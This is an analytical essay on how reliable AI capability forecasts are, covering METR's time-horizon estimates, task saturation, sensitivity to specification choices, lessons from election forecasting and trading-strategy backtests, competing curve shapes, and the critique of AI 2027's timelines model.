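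Only some tasks help to estimate a given model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Tasks that the model always or never solves add little. Most of the models that set records in 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite had only 14 tasks in that range. The revision more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of these, down from six in the original suite.

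Even the timed tasks usually have only about four human attempts each, some of them failures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation, which widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

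The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all tasks in the same proportion multiplies every horizon by the same number and doesn't change the slope. If the proportion grows with task length, the slope changes too. According to METR's January note, Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author, pointed out that if the times for long tasks are systematically too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025. ErnestScribbler raises the related possibility that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data to test it.

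The January revision gives some idea of how much the slope depends on the choice of tasks. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%. With the early points lower and the late ones higher, the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the two fits use slightly different sets of models. The long-run doubling time did not change, partly because the three oldest points were the same in both versions.

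The new figure of 131 days lies just inside the old interval of 129 to 211, but this is only limited reassurance because, as METR points out, the interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks. The revised suite kept 155 of the original 170 tasks, some in altered form. METR attributes the change to the new tasks coming from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the revised trend measures something slightly different.

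The testing software also affects the horizon estimates, though less than the tasks do. METR ran five models on the original tasks under both its old and its new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 minutes to 164, while GPT-4o's went from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. METR attributes most of the overall revision to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

METR applied the same method to other kinds of work and found similar exponential trends in several other domains, although horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. This is good evidence that the growth is not an accident of one set of tasks, but it is only a partial check because it adds more tasks without adding more independently developed models.

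### Estimates near the suite's ceiling

METR's first estimate for Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper end is 11 times the lower, a gap of about three and a half doublings, or two years of progress at the long-run rate. Earlier intervals had typically extended about a factor of two in each direction. The January note says it is entirely unclear whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether one model is 10% or 20% ahead of another.

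The long tasks added in Time Horizon 1.1 helped for a short while. They lowered the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Opus 4.6 then came out in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, by Ajeya Cotra of METR (2026), gives Opus 4.6's horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

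To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails. As the task set saturates and these run out, the horizon moves towards or beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate depends increasingly on the assumed shape of the curve. The results can still rule out a low horizon, because the model has solved many longer tasks, but they can't rule out a very high one. The upper end of the range for Opus 4.6 is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it.

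METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes even the expanded suite as "now nearly saturated". In early March METR corrected a statistical fitting error that had affected its measurements. On 8 May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart and posted the warning about estimates above 16 hours. Mythos was the last model on that version of the chart, and METR had published no horizon for some recent models, including Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. METR cautions against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It says that its capacity is limited and that it tends to prioritize models that matter for its risk assessments, so the gaps in the series are not random.

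In the November update, Kinniment and colleagues conclude that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". The update's longer tasks are hard enough that the strongest models again fail some of them. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months from the update, so the fast growth since 2024 has continued on a new set of tasks. This is stronger evidence for the trend than another point on the saturated suite would have been. However, a forecaster who combines the old and new figures into one series has to assume that an hour of human work means the same on both sets of tasks.

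METR also added open-ended tasks whose answers software can't easily check, such as designing a new evaluation for AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, had nevertheless reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Two grades a year apart can show improvement, but not whether it is steady, speeding up or slowing down. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

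### Seven models with both compute and a time horizon

Forecasters often want to relate capability to another variable, such as training compute, which requires models with both measurements. Costa (2026) counted these models in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*. The audit began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but became a study of whether the public data could support such a forecast. It covers 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, including 35 open-weight systems (anyone can download the trained model) and 27 closed ones.

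| | Open-weight | Closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in the sample | 35 | 27 | 62 |
| With a training compute estimate | 35 | 8 | 43 |
| With a METR time horizon | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| With both | 0 | 7 | 7 |

Compute figures exist for 43 systems and time horizons for 26, but only seven systems have both. A line fitted to those seven leaves at most five degrees of freedom. The seven are also not a random subset. None of the closed 2026 systems in the sample has a compute estimate, so the seven can't show whether the relation between compute and time horizon still holds for the newest models.

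The overlap would be somewhat larger with METR's older estimates. Costa uses only the horizons from Time Horizon 1.1, but METR had measured several open-weight models under the original version, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. A forecaster who used those older horizons would have to convert them to their Time Horizon 1.1 equivalents.

Costa estimated that conversion by fitting a line to the logarithms of the horizons of seven systems measured on both versions. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplies every horizon by the same factor. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old version corresponds to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. Dividing the old post-2023 doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to the 131 that METR found. Much of the apparent acceleration between the two versions could therefore come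 from the change of measure. The slope is fairly stable, staying between 1.126 and 1.275 when any one system is dropped, but the method ignores the error in the old horizons.

The audit also traced 71 quantitative results to their sources and found that 52 of them (73%) came from METR's time-horizon programme. Costa summarizes this concentration by squaring each source's share, adding the squares and taking the inverse. This gives 1.85, so the results are as concentrated as if they came from fewer than two equally large sources, although 16 sources appear at least once. The figure measures concentration, not the effective sample size of a trend, but it shows how much would change if METR's method had an unnoticed bias.

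The 73% depends on how results are counted and which systems were selected. The audit includes a 50% and an 80% horizon for each of 26 systems, which would account for exactly 52 results. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so one could instead count each system once, which would give METR 26 results out of 45, or 58%. Costa chose systems that had the records needed for the planned forecast, along with some of historical or current importance, and calls the result "an audit sample, not a census". A collection built around the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, would look much less dependent on METR.

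This selection is less likely to explain why so few systems have data on both compute and time horizons. Costa has horizons for 26 systems, the same number that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's public data, so a larger sample would probably have added few more horizons. The overlap would grow only if developers published their compute or METR tested more open-weight models. There is little data linking METR's two versions because some older models are no longer available to test. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a slope 10% away from 1 would take about 31 systems measured on both versions, but METR re-estimated only 14.

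## Choices made before the fit is reported

The long-run line through METR's time horizons has only two coefficients, but before fitting it, METR had to choose which AI models to include, which tasks to keep, how to turn success rates into a horizon, and whether to report the horizon at 50% or 80% success. A forecaster who extends the line also chooses a starting date and a shape for the curve. Together, these choices are called a specification. If people make some of them after seeing the results, the fit is more flexible than its two coefficients suggest, and the usual count of degrees of freedom doesn't include the extra flexibility.

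### What a search finds in pure noise

Suppose a forecaster fits a regression to 14 election results using five columns of random numbers. The expected R² is 5/13, or 0.38, because 14 results can vary around their average in 13 independent ways, and each random column accounts for one thirteenth of the variation on average. Adjusted R², which many election forecasters report, corrects for this, and its expected value here is zero.

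However, the correction counts only the variables in the published formula and doesn't account for any formulas the forecaster tried and dropped. Suppose a forecaster tries twenty useless formulas, each with a 5% chance of passing a significance test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

Real formulas share variables and data, so twenty of them offer fewer chances of a fluke than twenty independent ones. But twenty is a small number, since *p* candidate variables allow 2<sup>p</sup> different formulas, or 1,024 for ten candidates, as Montgomery and Nyhan (2010) point out in *Bayesian Model Averaging*. They argue that presenting one formula after such a search systematically understates the uncertainty. Bartels (1997), in *Specification Uncertainty and Model Averaging*, noted that analysts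 sometimes report, and more often produce, results from many alternative models, and that classical statistics is poorly suited to this.

Mind Matters describes two weather models by Gary Smith, one using nine temperatures and the other five. For the five-temperature model, Smith collected the daily highs and lows in 25 cities, which made 50 variables, and had software try all 2,118,760 combinations of five. The predictions of the model he chose had a correlation of 0.94 with the popular vote from 1980 to 2016.

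That correlation gives an R² of 0.88. Five random variables, chosen without any search, would average an R² of 0.56 on ten elections. The adjusted R² is 0.74, which would look respectable for an election model, because the adjustment accounts for the use of five variables but not for the search through two million combinations. When Smith applied the model to the elections from 1940 to 1976, it performed terribly.

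### The same elections under different specifications

Election forecasters have better reasons for their variables than Smith had for his, but the theory that voters reward a good economy doesn't settle which economic measure to use, or over what period. In March 2001, a few months after the forecasters got Al Gore's result wrong, the political scientists Larry Bartels and John Zaller published *Presidential Vote Models: A Recount*. Bartels (2007) later wrote in *Partisan Biases in Economic Accountability* that they had compared several economic measures and checked how much the results depended on the rest of the formula. They also averaged across specifications instead of relying on a single one.

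Estimates of how far back voters look depended on the specification. Douglas Hibbs's model weights income growth over the whole presidential term, and Hibbs could not reject the hypothesis that growth counts equally throughout. According to the political scientist Christopher Achen, slightly different versions by Bartels and Zaller gave discount rates of 0.7 or 0.8. If the rate applies to each quarter, as in Hibbs's formula, growth a year earlier gets 24% or 41% of the latest quarter's weight.

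Bartels's own later analysis covers the 14 elections from 1952 to 2004. Each percentage point of total income growth over the last three years of a term raises the margin of the president's party by about 1.4 points. If only election-year growth is counted, each point raises it by 3.6. Three years of 3% growth have about the same total as years of 4%, 4% and 1%, so the first version gives about the same margin for both, but the second gives margins 7.2 points apart.

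The election-year version fits better, and Bartels concluded that voters had "utterly forgotten" growth in a president's second year. Ray Fair had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the 1992 election. According to Brookings' *Forecasting the Presidential Election* (1996), he decided that voters take a longer view of the economy and may have blamed George H. W. Bush for slow growth in 1990 and 1991. Fair and Bartels used different variables and partly different elections, and each conclusion was reasonable given the data behind it.

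After choosing a variable, a forecaster still has to decide which release of the data to use. Mark Kayser of the Hertie School and a co-author compared first estimates of economic growth with later revisions, which often differ by a factor of two or more. Across four election forecasting models, the errors grew as the data were revised. They suggest this is because voters respond to news reports, which use the first estimates. A forecaster who uses the latest revised figures, as most would by default, could therefore be making the model worse.

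Forecasters also change their rules after seeing results. The historian Allan Lichtman predicts elections from 13 true-or-false questions. Smith notes that the original 1981 version had 12, and that Lichtman later dropped one, added two and rewrote another. Helmut Norpoth's model used all presidential primaries before 1952, only New Hampshire's from 1952 to 2004, and then New Hampshire's and South Carolina's. Each change may have had a good reason, but together they make it easier to fit past results. In 2020 Norpoth's model gave Donald Trump at least a 91% chance of re-election and predicted he would most likely win 362 electoral votes, but he lost with 232.

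A forecaster can average over specifications instead of picking one, as Bartels and Zaller did. Bayesian model averaging gives each specification a prior probability, then updates that probability according to how well the specification accounts for the data. The combined forecast is the average of the specifications' forecasts, weighted by the updated probabilities. Its variance is the average variance within the specifications plus the variance between their forecasts, and a forecaster who reports only one specification leaves out the second part.

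For the 1996 election, for example, Brookings lists forecasts for Bill Clinton of 57% from Abramowitz, 55% to 56% from Wlezien and Erikson, and 49.5% from Fair. Suppose each deserved equal weight and had a standard error of 2 points. The average is 54.0%, close to the 54.7% Clinton received, but the standard error rises to 3.8 points because the forecasts disagree. Averaging helped little in 2000 because all the forecasts were too high.

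Model averaging can't account for specifications nobody thought to include. Montgomery and Nyhan criticize Bartels's 1997 examples because the examples average only a handful of published models, which in effect gives every other model a probability of zero. Montgomery and Nyhan's own method assumes that the form of the equation is known, so it would not help a forecaster who has the right variables but the wrong curve. Lauderdale and Linzer (2015), in *Under-performing, over-performing, or just performing?*, found that existing fundamentals forecasts generally overlooked uncertainty about specification.

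### How METR's choices affect Claude Opus 4.6

METR has tested some of its own choices in public. In a note from March 2026, METR examined how much its time horizons depend on the analysis, a question that had become more pressing as the strongest models ran out of tasks they could fail. METR assumes that an AI model's chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)),

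where σ is the S-shaped function, *h* is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)<sup>1/β</sup>. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's fit gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. This is a very shallow curve, since tasks have to become about ten times longer for the success rate to fall from 80% to 50%.

Until 3 March, the curves were shallow partly because of a mistake. METR's software included a penalty on steep slopes. This technique, called regularization, can reduce overfitting, but it pulled every slope towards zero, which METR had no good reason to do. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so a curve that falls too gently reaches 50% at too long a task length. A weak model's horizon tends to be underestimated instead. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or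 about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

The S-shaped curve itself causes a similar problem. It implies that a strong model should almost never fail very short tasks, but models occasionally do. In the fitting method, a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% adds ten times as large a penalty as a failure on a task rated at 50%, so these failures flatten the fitted curve. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the better results lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9.

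METR then tried about a dozen ways to draw the curve. Some allowed for a small failure rate on even the easiest tasks, some used other S-shapes, and some smoothed the success rates without assuming a formula. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and about 2 in the 80% horizon. Most alternatives gave a lower 50% horizon and a higher 80% horizon than METR's usual curve. The variation was generally smaller for other AI models, because Opus 4.6 was the closest to the upper limit of the task set.

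METR normally estimates a separate slope for each AI model, which means estimating 40 quantities for the 20 models in the note. Giving all the models the same slope requires only 21. To compare the two approaches, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted the curve, and predicted the results on the missing family. The shared slope had the lowest error on both measures, which suggests that the separate slopes were overfitted. With the shared slope, the estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 is about 8 hours 20 minutes.

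The best of a dozen methods will look a little better than it is. But METR also found that predictions kept improving as it pulled the slopes closer together, which makes a lucky result less likely. The test only covers new tasks for the same AI models, so it doesn't measure how well a trend predicts later models.

The choice of tasks had an even larger effect. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, including all five from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Without the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons change by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from a few RE-Bench tasks that Opus 4.5 had often failed and Opus 4.6 almost always solved. METR's explanation is that Opus 4.6 is especially good at optimization problems. Training on the public tasks could also explain the drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them,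 and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorization. If METR is right, the 12-hour figure is legitimate, but it depends heavily on a handful of tasks.

The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The tasks that seem longest probably have times that are too high, which would inflate the strongest models' horizons. To estimate the effect, METR added extra noise to the times, measured how the horizons changed, and extended the trend back to zero noise. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%. METR considers a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60% possible, and the method itself extrapolates beyond the data.

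| Specification | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

METR concludes that reasonable analysis choices generally keep the estimate inside its very wide intervals, and that the selection of tasks matters more than the analysis. This is right for one change at a time. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and each change in the table, made alone, gives an estimate well inside it. But the last row combines two changes, and its estimate is at the bottom of the interval. With a third change, allowing for a small failure rate on easy tasks, the estimate is 5 hours 9 minutes, slightly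 below the interval. METR calculates the interval by resampling tasks and runs, so it isn't designed to cover analysis choices like these.

Like other errors in single horizons, these choices affect the long-run trend much less than they affect a comparison of two recent models or a line fitted to a single year of data.

### Which AI models enter the trend

A forecaster who accepts METR's horizons still has to choose which ones to fit. The forecast to 2030 in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* uses only the ten models, out of 32, whose names contain "gpt". This leaves out OpenAI's o1 and o3 but includes the open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Four of the ten are versions of GPT-4, so the fit has fewer than ten independent observations. The paper doesn't explain why it selects models by name.

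The choice of models seems to have had little effect on the estimate. The ten models give a doubling time of about seven months, and the paper's supplement reports 6.8 months for all 32, with an interval from 6.0 to 7.8. Readers can check this only because the supplement states the rule for choosing the ten and gives both results.

The paper's chart of doubling times depends more on selection. It shows 12 indicators, from training compute to industrial robots in China, all growing exponentially. According to the supplement, the researchers began with 298 variables and kept those with an R² of at least 0.50, a positive doubling time and a reasonably narrow interval. That left 158, from which they picked 12 as representative. An indicator with flat or erratic growth could not have passed, so the chart gives good examples of fast growth but can't show how common exponential growth is among AI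 indicators. One of the 12, the size of the smallest model to reach a given MMLU score, has an R² of 0.96 but was fitted to five points, the minimum the researchers allowed.

### Corrections for searching

The simplest correction for multiple tests is to make each one stricter. With twenty tests, requiring each to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5% keeps the chance of any false discovery just under 5%. This is useful for deciding whether a variable matters at all, but it helps less with AI trends, because time horizons have clearly grown and the uncertainty is about how fast. A significance test doesn't show how much the estimated growth rate depends on the specification.

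Preregistration limits the search over specifications. The forecaster publishes the specification, including the rule for which AI models count, before the new data exist, and can't quietly change it later. This doesn't undo choices inspired by data the forecaster has already seen, but it makes the next observations a fair test. AI forecasters wait only months for the next leading model, compared with the four years election forecasters wait for each test, although successive models are not independent tests.

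Forecasters can also hold back some existing data for testing, but each held-back set gives a fair test only once. If a forecaster tries twenty specifications on it and keeps the best, they have used the test data to choose the specification. Fair's check on the elections from 1964 to 1988 had this weakness.

Investors face the same problem on a much larger scale, since a computer can test millions of trading strategies on past prices. A common score for a strategy is the Sharpe ratio, its average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a correction that compares the best strategy's score with the score that luck alone would be expected to produce. If *N* independent strategies are all worthless, and their measured Sharpe ratios have standard deviation *s*, the best is expected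 to reach about

*s*[(1 − γ)Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/*N*) + γΦ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/(*N*e))],

where γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718 and Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*q*) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *q*. The best of 20 worthless strategies is expected to score about 1.9 standard deviations above zero, and the best of 1,000 about 3.3.

With five years of monthly returns, the best of 20 strategies with no real edge should have an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.85. Suppose an investor finds a strategy with a ratio of 1.0. If the investor tried no others, and the strategy's returns follow a normal distribution, the formula gives about a 99% probability that it has a real edge. If it was the best of 20, the probability falls to 63%. The record is the same in both cases, so judging it requires knowing how many strategies the investor tried.

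*The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published book, tries to apply this correction to forecasts of artificial general intelligence. Kacper Saks, an engineer who builds trading systems, had repeatedly developed strategies that looked very good on past data but failed when he tested them properly. He saw the same pattern in AI forecasts and devised a method for widening their intervals to account for the search that produced them. Before doing the calculation, he preregistered a prediction that the method would widen the interval of a 2024 forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner at least 2.3-fold. The interval widened 1.285-fold. Saks reports the failure prominently, and preregistration made it impossible to hide.

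The deflated Sharpe ratio is a probability, according to the documentation for fynance's *deflated_sharpe_ratio*, so using it to decide how much to widen an AI forecast's interval takes further assumptions. Saks acknowledges that the original method assumes independent returns from a process that doesn't change, while AI progress has neither property. He also acknowledges that forecasters rarely disclose how many versions they tried, and that someone would have to invent an equivalent of the Sharpe ratio for AI capabilities.

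The correction removes the advantage gained by picking the best of many results. A forecaster who fixed one specification in advance would not need it, but the interval could still be far too narrow if progress changed pace. For AI trends, that risk may well be larger than the bias from searching over specifications.

Saks's more useful point is that many combinations of choices go untested. Tom Davidson's 2023 simulation of how quickly AI could automate cognitive work has about 70 adjustable parameters, which form 2,415 possible pairs. According to Saks, the published sensitivity analysis mostly changes one parameter at a time. As with Opus 4.6, changes that look harmless individually can add up.

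Saks also recommends reconstructing a forecast using only the information available when it was published, then comparing it with what has happened since. This test doesn't require an estimate of how many versions the forecaster tried, and several AI forecasts are now old enough for it.

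## Curves that agree about the past and disagree about the future

A forecaster who extends a trend for several years has to assume its shape, and few other choices affect the forecast as much. METR's time horizons are compatible with steady exponential growth, growth that keeps speeding up, and growth that later levels off. These curves stay close together over the years METR has measured, then separate quickly.

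### Three shapes for the same record

Exponential growth takes a starting horizon H₀ to H₀ × 2<sup>t/d</sup> after time *t*, with a constant doubling time *d*.

If the doubling time itself shrinks, growth is faster than exponential, or superexponential. Suppose each doubling takes a fraction α less time than the one before. Adding up the doubling times gives a horizon of

H₀(1 − α*t*/*d*)<sup>−k</sup>, where *k* = −ln 2/ln(1 − α).

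If each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, *k* is about 6.6. The bracket reaches zero at *t* = *d*/α, where the horizon becomes infinite. A gentler version adds a squared term to the logarithm of the horizon, making it log₂H₀ + *t*/*d* + *ct*². It keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite.

An S-shaped (logistic) curve has a ceiling *K*:

*K*/(1 + e<sup>−r(t − t*)</sup>),

where *r* sets the speed of growth and *t*\* is the inflection point. Before the inflection the horizon gains more hours each month than the month before, and afterwards it gains fewer. At the inflection it is exactly half of *K*. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost exponential. At 10% of the ceiling it is 10% below the exponential it started on, and at the inflection it is 50% below. That gap is no larger than METR's usual margin of error for a single horizon, so one measurement taken at the inflection could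 still look like part of an exponential.

The table shows an invented example. The exponential doubles every six months. The superexponential curve takes 8.4 months to double the first time, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The S-curve has a ceiling of 16 hours.

| Year | Exponential | Superexponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 min | 1.3 min | 0.8 min |
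| 1 | 4 min | 3.6 min | 3.6 min |
| 2 | 16 min | 12 min | 15 min |
| 3 | 64 min | 52 min | 63 min |
| 4 | 256 min | 338 min | 221 min |
| 5 | 17 h | 79 h | 9 h |
| 6 | 68 h | 7,000 h | 14 h |

At the yearly marks from 0 to 4, the curves differ by at most a factor of about 1.6, so a forecaster with a dozen noisy measurements would struggle to tell them apart. By year 6, the highest forecast is about 500 times the lowest, and the superexponential curve reaches infinity shortly after year 7.

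The shape of a trend also depends on the units. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Outside that range, it rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If AI ability improved at a steady rate, the time horizon would still grow faster between 2 and 30 minutes than before or after. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart, but their result means that a bend in it may not reflect a change in how fast AI ability is improving.

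### A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data

METR first estimates each AI model's horizon and then fits a line to them. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), a LessWrong post, combines both steps in one statistical model and tries several shapes for the trend.

The post uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students on questions of unequal difficulty. Each AI model has an ability, and each task has a difficulty and a slope. These determine the chance of success through the same kind of formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. A task's expected difficulty increases linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. A random term lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and they turn out to differ a lot.

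The last part of the model makes ability a function of release date, which the post models as a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a saturating curve. A straight line in ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with prior probabilities for all the unknown quantities and updates them together on METR's results. This gives a range of possible trends for each shape, which the post uses to calculate when the 50% horizon will reach a given length.

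The post compares the curve shapes by scoring each one with a leave-one-out test like the one election forecasters use. The scores differ by at most about six points, which the post treats as a tie. The test also doesn't favor any curve's forecast, because leaving out one result at a time mainly checks how well a curve fills gaps in the existing record.

| Trend in ability | Quantities in the trend | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
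|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | 4 | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages over the possible trends. For the 125-year horizon, the linear and quadratic averages are 31 months apart, slightly more than the width of the linear interval. Each interval is computed as if its own trend shape were correct, so a forecaster who publishes only one leaves out the uncertainty about the shape. The post adds that all the intervals are too narrow because it treats the human times as known.

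The post also included a model in which ability becomes infinite on a particular date. The data barely moved the estimate of that date from its prior, so a singularity date forecast with this model would mostly have reflected the forecaster's initial assumption.

The power law can describe growth that is faster or slower than exponential, and the data did not support the slower kind. However, the saturating curve, which also slows down, fitted about as well as the others. The evidence against a slowdown therefore applies only to the kind of slowdown a power law can describe.

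Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the main analysis used only the newer version of METR's data, which left out earlier models going back to 2019. He guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full record best. The post's author then refitted all the shapes to the combined data. Their scores were even closer, at most about three points apart, but the early models introduced a kink that no single smooth curve followed well. The shape remained uncertain even with the older data, partly because the underlying process may have changed during that period.

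Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, also disputed the post's claim that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too high. The post's author had argued that METR ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. They replied that METR's simple curve already reflects this variation because it is fitted to all the tasks at each length. The author conceded that the post had misdescribed METR's method but stood by the lower figures. For what Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and the post's was about 5. Barry's own Bayesian model produced figures about twice METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that the post overstated the variation by treating guessed human times like measured ones. Using the post's 80% horizon instead of its 50% horizon delays the one-month dates by one to two years but doesn't settle which curve shape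 is right.

### An S-curve with its inflection in the past

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper by three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. METR had also considered an S-curve but found an inflection far in the future. The paper fitted an S-curve to 15 record-setting models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025, and estimated that the inflection came on 6 June 2025.

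The two fits differ partly because they use different measures of error. On METR's logarithmic scale, being wrong by a factor of two counts equally at one minute and at two hours. The Pennsylvania researchers minimized squared errors in the horizons themselves, so a 10% error on a 150-minute horizon adds 225 to the total, while estimating a one-minute horizon at five minutes adds only 16. The position of the inflection therefore depended mostly on the last few models.

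The paper also offers a reason to expect a plateau. It separates an AI model's base ability, which comes largely from more data and larger models, from the ability to reason step by step, which developers began to train explicitly with OpenAI's o1. The horizon is

γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where base and reasoning each follow their own S-curve and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted weights. Because the two abilities multiply, a new one can take over as an old one levels off. The researchers prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves keeps growing until the last inflection and then flattens. On this account, progress only looked exponential because reasoning arrived as base ability was slowing, and it will stop unless there is another breakthrough.

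The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The reasoning date was more than six months after the last model in the data, and it was based on at most eight models, all released since o1-preview in September 2024.

The evidence for the S-curves was their in-sample error. The simple S-curve had a mean squared error of 27, compared with 204 for the two-part S-curve model and 340 for METR's exponential. A two-part model made of exponentials had an error of 2,875, but it becomes an ordinary exponential if its reasoning term is made negligible, so it could have come very close to METR's 340. Its error was higher because the researchers fitted it to the task results rather than to the horizons. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which shape is right. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is unfair, that the new models have more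 parameters, and that continued exponential growth is plausible.

*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a blog post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released models on the day the paper appeared, "effectively debunking the paper in real time". A single release can rule out an S-curve with a low ceiling, though not every S-curve. The leading models of mid-2025 had horizons of about two hours, and a logistic curve's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection, so the simple S-curve implied a ceiling of about four hours. METR had already put Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, though with a wide interval. Cotra's range for Opus 4.6 starts at 5.3 hours, above that ceiling.

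The two-part model lasted a little longer, since its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. In November, Kinniment and colleagues still found rapid improvement. According to Faisal's account of their results, the strongest models could finish tasks about a work week long. Both of the plateaus the paper predicted were therefore too early. A later plateau remains possible, because a forecaster can raise the ceiling and fit the new points as well. The researchers could also say that another breakthrough had occurred, but unless they identified it independently of the trend, their theory would be compatible with any result.

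### The dispute over AI 2027

Fitting a superexponential curve involves a similar problem, which led to a long argument about *AI 2027*. This scenario, published in April 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. An accompanying timelines model forecast when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply.

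The simpler version of the model extended METR's 80% time horizon from a starting value of 15 minutes. It gave a weight of about 45% to a superexponential curve in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, shows that the horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, whatever its starting value. When one reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026.

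The model originally treated the 10% figure as certain. With the same initial doubling time, 8% would delay the infinite horizon to 56 months, and 15% would bring it forward to 30 months. A chart caption on the *AI 2027* website used 15%. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, confirmed to titotal that the chart was only meant to give a rough sense of the model.

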